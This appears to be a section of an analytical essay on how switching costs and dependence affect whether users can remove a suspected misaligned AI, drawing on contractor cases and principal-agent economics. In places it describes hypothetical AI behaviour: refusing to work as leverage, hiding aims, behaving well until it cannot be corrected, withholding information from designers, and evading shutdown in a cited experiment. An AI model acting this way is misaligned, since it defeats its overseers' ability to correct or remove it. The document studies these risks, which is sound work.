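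### A system that sets terms and a system left running

An AI system could in principle exploit its position openly by refusing to work until its users gave it something. It would need aims of its own, an understanding of how much its users depended on it, and the ability to withhold its work. Refusing would also reveal that it was misaligned, which would give its users and developer a strong reason to remove or retrain it. The nearest parallel among the contractor cases is Elon Musk's threat to retire the Dragon spacecraft, a threat he withdrew within hours. The AI agents in the hold-up experiment drove hard bargains on behalf of the companies they represented rather than for aims of their own.

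A system that stays in place because removing it would cost too much doesn't have to negotiate. It only has to keep working. Its users notice something worrying, look at what a change would involve, and decide to live with the problem. Most of the contractor cases were closer to this. The FAA kept its network supplier after a serious failure, and the British government extended Palantir's NHS contract. Neither company had to threaten to stop work.

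Barrett and colleagues describe a similar division in the literature between active loss of control, in which an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, and passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. A system left running because of its switching cost fits neither description exactly, since its users may be watching it closely and know the risks. After the nationwide ground stop, the transport secretary wanted more monitoring of L3Harris, though he couldn't yet do without the company.

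A contractor gains pay by staying, but what an AI system would gain is less clear. *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, by Carlier and Davidson, reviews whether the economics of delegation can help assess AI risk. They suggest that computing power could take the place of pay. They also point out that people switch some systems off after each task, which limits what those systems can carry over to the next one. On this view, dependence is more dangerous when a system keeps its memory and access for months than when it answers one question at a time.

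### How the cost of leaving changes the decision to remove a system

Suppose a user suspects that an AI system is misaligned. Let *p* be the probability that it is, *L* the loss it would cause if misaligned and left in place, and *S* the switching cost. Removing the system is worthwhile if *p* × *L* is greater than *S*. With *L* at $500 million and *S* at $10 million, removal is worthwhile once *p* exceeds 2 percent. If *S* rises to $100 million, *p* must exceed 20 percent.

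A user with a higher switching cost needs stronger warning signs to justify removing the system. Suppose two users with different switching costs both put the chance of misalignment, *p*, at 1 percent, then see an incident that is ten times as likely with a misaligned system as with a sound one. The odds of misalignment rise from 1:99 to 10:99, so *p* rises to about 9 percent. The user with the lower switching cost should now remove the system. The other user should keep it until a second, independent incident of the same kind raises *p* to about 50 percent. That user has tolerated the first warning sign, as step 4 of the argument about AI predicts, without being careless or deceived.

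In the formula, the loss and the switching cost are independent, but in practice they often grow together. If a company uses a system in ten times as many departments, the damage it could do and the cost of removing it may both rise tenfold, which leaves the threshold at 2 percent. Users become more tolerant only when the switching cost grows faster than the possible loss. For example, writing hundreds of local overtime rules into payroll software makes it much harder to replace but hardly more dangerous. Giving the software access to the firm's bank account should make users less tolerant, because it raises the possible loss much more than the switching cost.

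The decision also depends on who bears the loss. If other people would bear nine-tenths of the $500 million loss, a firm would compare the switching cost with only $50 million. It would then keep a system that cost $10 million to replace until *p* passed 20 percent. If replacement cost $100 million, the firm would save money by keeping the system even if it were certain the system was misaligned. Regulation or liability could correct this by making the firm count the whole loss.

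Several other simplifications matter in practice. Restricting a system's access may cost much less than replacing it. The Pentagon allowed itself six months for removal, and a misaligned system could do harm during a changeover that long. Waiting for better evidence can be sensible, but the switching cost may rise in the meantime. If the possible loss is a global catastrophe, the threshold probability for removal becomes far too small for anyone to estimate reliably. For example, a loss of $50 trillion would justify spending $100 million on removal at a probability of 0.0002 percent.

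### Why an AI system may be easier to replace than a contractor

Only Lockheed Martin and its subcontractors could supply the missing data for the F-35, whereas several companies sell language models of similar ability. Users also give these models much of their work in plain language, and a rival model can use the same instructions, though it may follow them differently. Custom code written for one vendor's business software, by contrast, usually runs only on that software. In the Pentagon's case, a source close to Palantir said swapping the models themselves was simple.

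AI may also reduce the cost of replacing the software around a model. One example is Bun, a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs. Its developer, Jarred Sumner, decided to move it from the programming language Zig to another, Rust. He estimated that doing this by hand would have taken a small team a year, during which they would have had to stop fixing bugs. With Claude, it took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices, according to *The Rustification of Bun*.

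According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, groups of Claude agents working in parallel translated 535,496 lines of Bun's code from Zig to Rust in about two days. Two adversarial reviews checked each change before it went in. None of the code compiled at that point, meaning the computer could not yet turn it into a working program, and Claude spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) later found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that the new version of Bun was probably running on millions of devices.

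Anthropic had an interest in this result. Sumner (2026) discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he works there, and that he used a model it had not yet released. Willison's check leaves little doubt that the new code works, but it doesn't show how expensive the code will be to maintain.

Sumner also had unusually good conditions. He had started Bun himself and had all the old code, which specified exactly what the new code should do. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* argues that programming agents do best when a task has clear requirements and resembles earlier work, and much worse when they have to move an old system full of undocumented connections and business rules. A payroll office whose vendor holds the code would be in the second position, as would the Department of Homeland Security, which lacks the source code for its fingerprint-matching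 software.

*The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* gives two further reasons for caution. Operating, maintaining and improving business software usually accounts for 60 to 80 percent of its lifetime cost, so cheaper programming mainly reduces the smaller share spent on building it. Vendors can also use AI to make leaving harder, for example by adding assistants that adapt to each customer's way of working. The paper still predicts that AI will moderately weaken lock-in for firms that write their own software, but it bases this on conceptual argument, not measurement.

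Being able to rewrite software cheaply helps a company least when it no longer trusts the AI agent that would do the rewriting. The company can't safely ask that agent to write its own replacement, so it would need a rival agent, or programmers who could still write the replacement or at least check it.

### Why it may be harder

A contractor is usually hired for a defined piece of work, but a single model can write code, answer customers and search records for the same organisation. A serious fault in one of these jobs therefore casts doubt on all of them. HMRC left its main IT contract in stages because it worried about interruptions and cost, not sabotage. An organisation that suspected its AI system of concealing its aims might not want to keep the system in place for three more years, but it could still withdraw it in stages, starting with the jobs in which it could do the most harm.

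Knowledge is also harder to recover from a model than from a contractor. The British tax authority could change suppliers partly because people who understood its systems moved to the new one. When a customer replaces a model, no staff bring over what the model learned about the customer's work. The customer can ask the model to write that knowledge down, which few contractors would do willingly, but the result would be only as reliable as the model, and the customer's own staff may no longer be able to check it. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* warns that firms that always buy their software may lack the skills to evaluate alternatives or move to them.

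Much of what a customer depends on may not be written down. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, an analysis of the companies and users involved in supplying AI, argue that applications built around one model's idiosyncrasies can be costly to "transplant" to another. The customer may have to retrain and test components, rebuild its engineers' working methods and retrain staff. It may not know some of the developer's choices that shaped the model's behaviour, so it can't tell in advance what will break. Hopkins and colleagues reason from how the industry is organised and do not estimate the cost of such moves.

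The most serious difficulty is that a replacement AI system may have the same flaw as the original. When the US Air Force bought fighter engines from General Electric, it got a different design from a company with different engineers. Two AI products, however, may share a base model, training data or methods. Hopkins and colleagues warn that one model's weaknesses can spread through everything developers build on it. Companies that train their models separately could still end up with the same fault if they use similar methods.

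If the replacement is misaligned with probability *q* and could do as much damage, removing a suspect system is worthwhile only if (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *S*, where *p* is the probability that the suspect system is misaligned, *L* is the possible loss and *S* is the switching cost. Suppose *p* is 20 percent, *L* is $500 million and *S* is $10 million. If *q* is 1 percent, switching reduces the expected loss by $95 million. If *q* is 19 percent, the reduction is only $5 million, which is less than the switching cost. The evidence that makes a user suspect one model may also be a reason to suspect its rivals, in which case *p* and *q* rise together.

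Dung and Mai note that AI developers increasingly combine several safety techniques because no single one is certain to work. The combination helps only to the extent that the techniques fail under different conditions. If two safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time, they fail together 1 percent of the time when their failures are independent, and 10 percent of the time when their failures always have the same cause. Similarly, a second source gives a customer little protection if it fails for the same reasons as the first.

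Nobody knows how strongly misalignment would be correlated across rival models. In the shutdown experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, models from both OpenAI and xAI tended to evade shutdown, but an instruction to comply worked much better on OpenAI's. A customer might therefore find that a rival model has the same fault but is easier to correct.

A rival model still helps if a supplier raises its price, goes out of business or withdraws a product, even if both models have the same hidden aims. Customers who want protection against misalignment would need a less similar alternative, such as simpler software or people who can do the work.

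### Payment, courts and reputation

A customer can satisfy a contractor with money and knows roughly what the contractor will do to get more. A misaligned AI system might have goals its users don't know about, such as wider access, more computing power or freedom from correction. It could accept a low price and strict terms as long as they let it stay in place, and the pricing formulas for lock-in would not show a problem.

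Courts restrain a contractor because it has assets to lose. They can also punish an AI supplier, which gives it a reason to look for faults in its models. Hopkins and colleagues doubt that the threat of punishment works well when several companies contribute to a product. The company that made the model and the customer that used it can each blame the other. Even when the threat works, a supplier can correct only the faults it is able to find.

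Reputation restrains a contractor only while it expects further business. A misaligned AI system that acted only when it expected that no one could correct it would have no reputation to protect afterwards.

Until then, however, the system would have more to lose than a contractor does. A company caught overcharging usually survives, but a developer could retrain or withdraw every copy of a model after one serious breach. A system that understood this might behave better than any contractor for years, so its good record would be weak evidence about its aims. For much the same reason, Williamson thought a customer learns little from years of good service about how a supplier will behave in a crisis. Small breaches by the system, if there were any, would be better evidence.

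### Incomplete contracts and incomplete instructions

Grossman and Hart showed that the owner of an asset decides what happens in cases the contract doesn't cover. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) find that the instructions developers give AI systems also leave cases uncovered. Their paper mainly concerns systems trained with a reward function, a rule that scores the system's actions. Like lawyers drafting contracts, designers leave things out of these rules because they can't think of every situation, some details take too much work to specify, and some aims are too hard to express.

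In their main example, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. One day there is a vase in its path. The reward function doesn't mention vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker on an equally incomplete contract would walk around the vase, because laws and customs fill the gap. She knows that her employer could deduct the cost or dismiss her, that other people would criticise her, and that she would feel ashamed.

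Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that penalties such as damages and lost business can easily be applied to an AI system. They propose building systems that predict whether a community would condemn an action and treat that condemnation as a loss. Today's language models, which learned from human writing, can often predict that people would object to breaking a vase. But a system can predict an objection without giving it any weight, and a misaligned system could use that prediction to work out what to hide.

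The paper also applies the idea of hold-up to AI, though it calls this part speculative. When two parties renegotiate a contract, they start from the old terms, and one side may have to pay the other to give them up. Similarly, a very capable system pursuing its original reward might need to be "bought out" before it accepted a better one. It might also withhold information from its designers to influence how they rewrote the reward.

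A developer can retrain a model without its agreement, whereas an employer cannot change an employee's motives. This gives the developer a large advantage over a customer dealing with a contractor. The developer keeps that advantage only while it has access to the system, can tell what needs changing, and can tolerate interrupting the service. Dependence most directly threatens its ability to tolerate an interruption.

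### What the economics of delegation can show

Economists call someone who delegates work the principal and whoever does it the agent. Suppose a payroll consultant finishes a job in three days but bills for five, because the firm can't tell how long it should take. The two extra days' pay is an agency rent, a gain the agent makes because the principal cannot see everything the agent knows and does. Writers on AI disagree about whether economists' decades of research on such problems is reassuring.

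The dispute began with *What failure looks like*, in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano described two ways people might gradually lose control. In the first, AI systems become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as higher profits or fewer complaints, and these goals drift away from what people want. In the second, training produces systems that seek influence and behave well as long as doing so helps them gain it. People eventually depend on so much automation that they could not recover if many systems failed together.

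The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this did not fit what economists know about delegation. He argues that losses to agents plausibly grow in proportion to the work they do. If a firm loses a tenth of the value of its projects to agents, doubling that value from 100 to 200 doubles the loss from 10 to 20, but the firm keeps 180 instead of 90. Economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and typically find that these agents earn modest rents. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch, for example, would be worse off with cleverer advisers. He thinks anyone who believes AI is radically different should have to make the case.

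Christiano answered that the same models also assume a perfectly rational principal. The child might suffer when a neighbouring monarch gets cleverer advisers, because competition between the kingdoms would force the child to hand over decisions too complex for him or her to follow. Hanson replied that a few models pair a less rational principal with a fully rational agent, and that these models don't produce huge rents.

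Hanson's list of what makes delegation harder includes how unusual an agent is and how easily agents can coordinate, but not how intelligent an agent is. Both factors are relevant to lock-in, because a customer that has adapted its work to one model has made that model hard to replace, and copies of a model might coordinate more easily than rival contractors do. Someone who accepts Hanson's reading of the economics can therefore still worry about dependence.

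Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario did not require unusually large rents. People might become richer in absolute terms while AI systems gained a growing share of influence over the future. The danger would come later, if there was a conflict. He compared this to the rise of China, which can make Americans better off unless the two countries fight. Carlier and Davidson conclude that the economic models are consistent with AI systems gaining some rents but do not cover what agents do with their gains.

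They think the models are even less informative about a sudden accident, in which an AI system does something catastrophic that its designers never considered. Most models rule out such accidents by assuming that the principal knows every action the agent could take. They asked the economist Daniel Garrett about a principal who rewards an AI system for reducing carbon dioxide and doesn't realise that one way to do it would kill everyone. He replied that it would be easy to write a model in which the reward led to disaster, but that the result would follow directly from the assumption. Hanson objected that people in ordinary business relationships also don't know many of the things their agents could do, so a useful model of this would be a contribution to economics in its own right.

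Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. They stress that small changes in a model's assumptions can reverse its conclusions, so nobody should expect a general answer about the size of an AI system's rents. Complex work that is hard to monitor tends to raise rents, while competition between similar agents lowers them. They suggest that guards who kill their own rulers may be a closer parallel to many AI scenarios than employees who avoid work.

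In a more recent paper, *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) are more optimistic about borrowing from economics. They apply principal-agent theory to systems in which one AI agent assigns tasks to others. The supervising agent may not see everything the others have read or how they reached their answers. Rauba and colleagues recommend better monitoring when the problem is hidden actions, and better tests before delegation when it is hidden aims. Economists also recommend bonuses, but a bonus works only if the principal knows what the agent values. A contractor usually values money, but the user of a misaligned AI system may still be trying to find out what it values.

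The exchange most relevant to lock-in is about enforcement. Stuart Armstrong, another AI researcher, replied to Hanson in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. As Carlier and Davidson summarise his objection, the economic models assume that somebody can enforce contracts, but institutions may be too weak to enforce them against advanced AI. Carlier and Davidson answer that people would quickly notice if they could not hold AI systems to their agreements, and would stop using them. That answer assumes that people could still do without the systems, whereas the FAA noticed the faults in its network and kept using it because it had no replacement.
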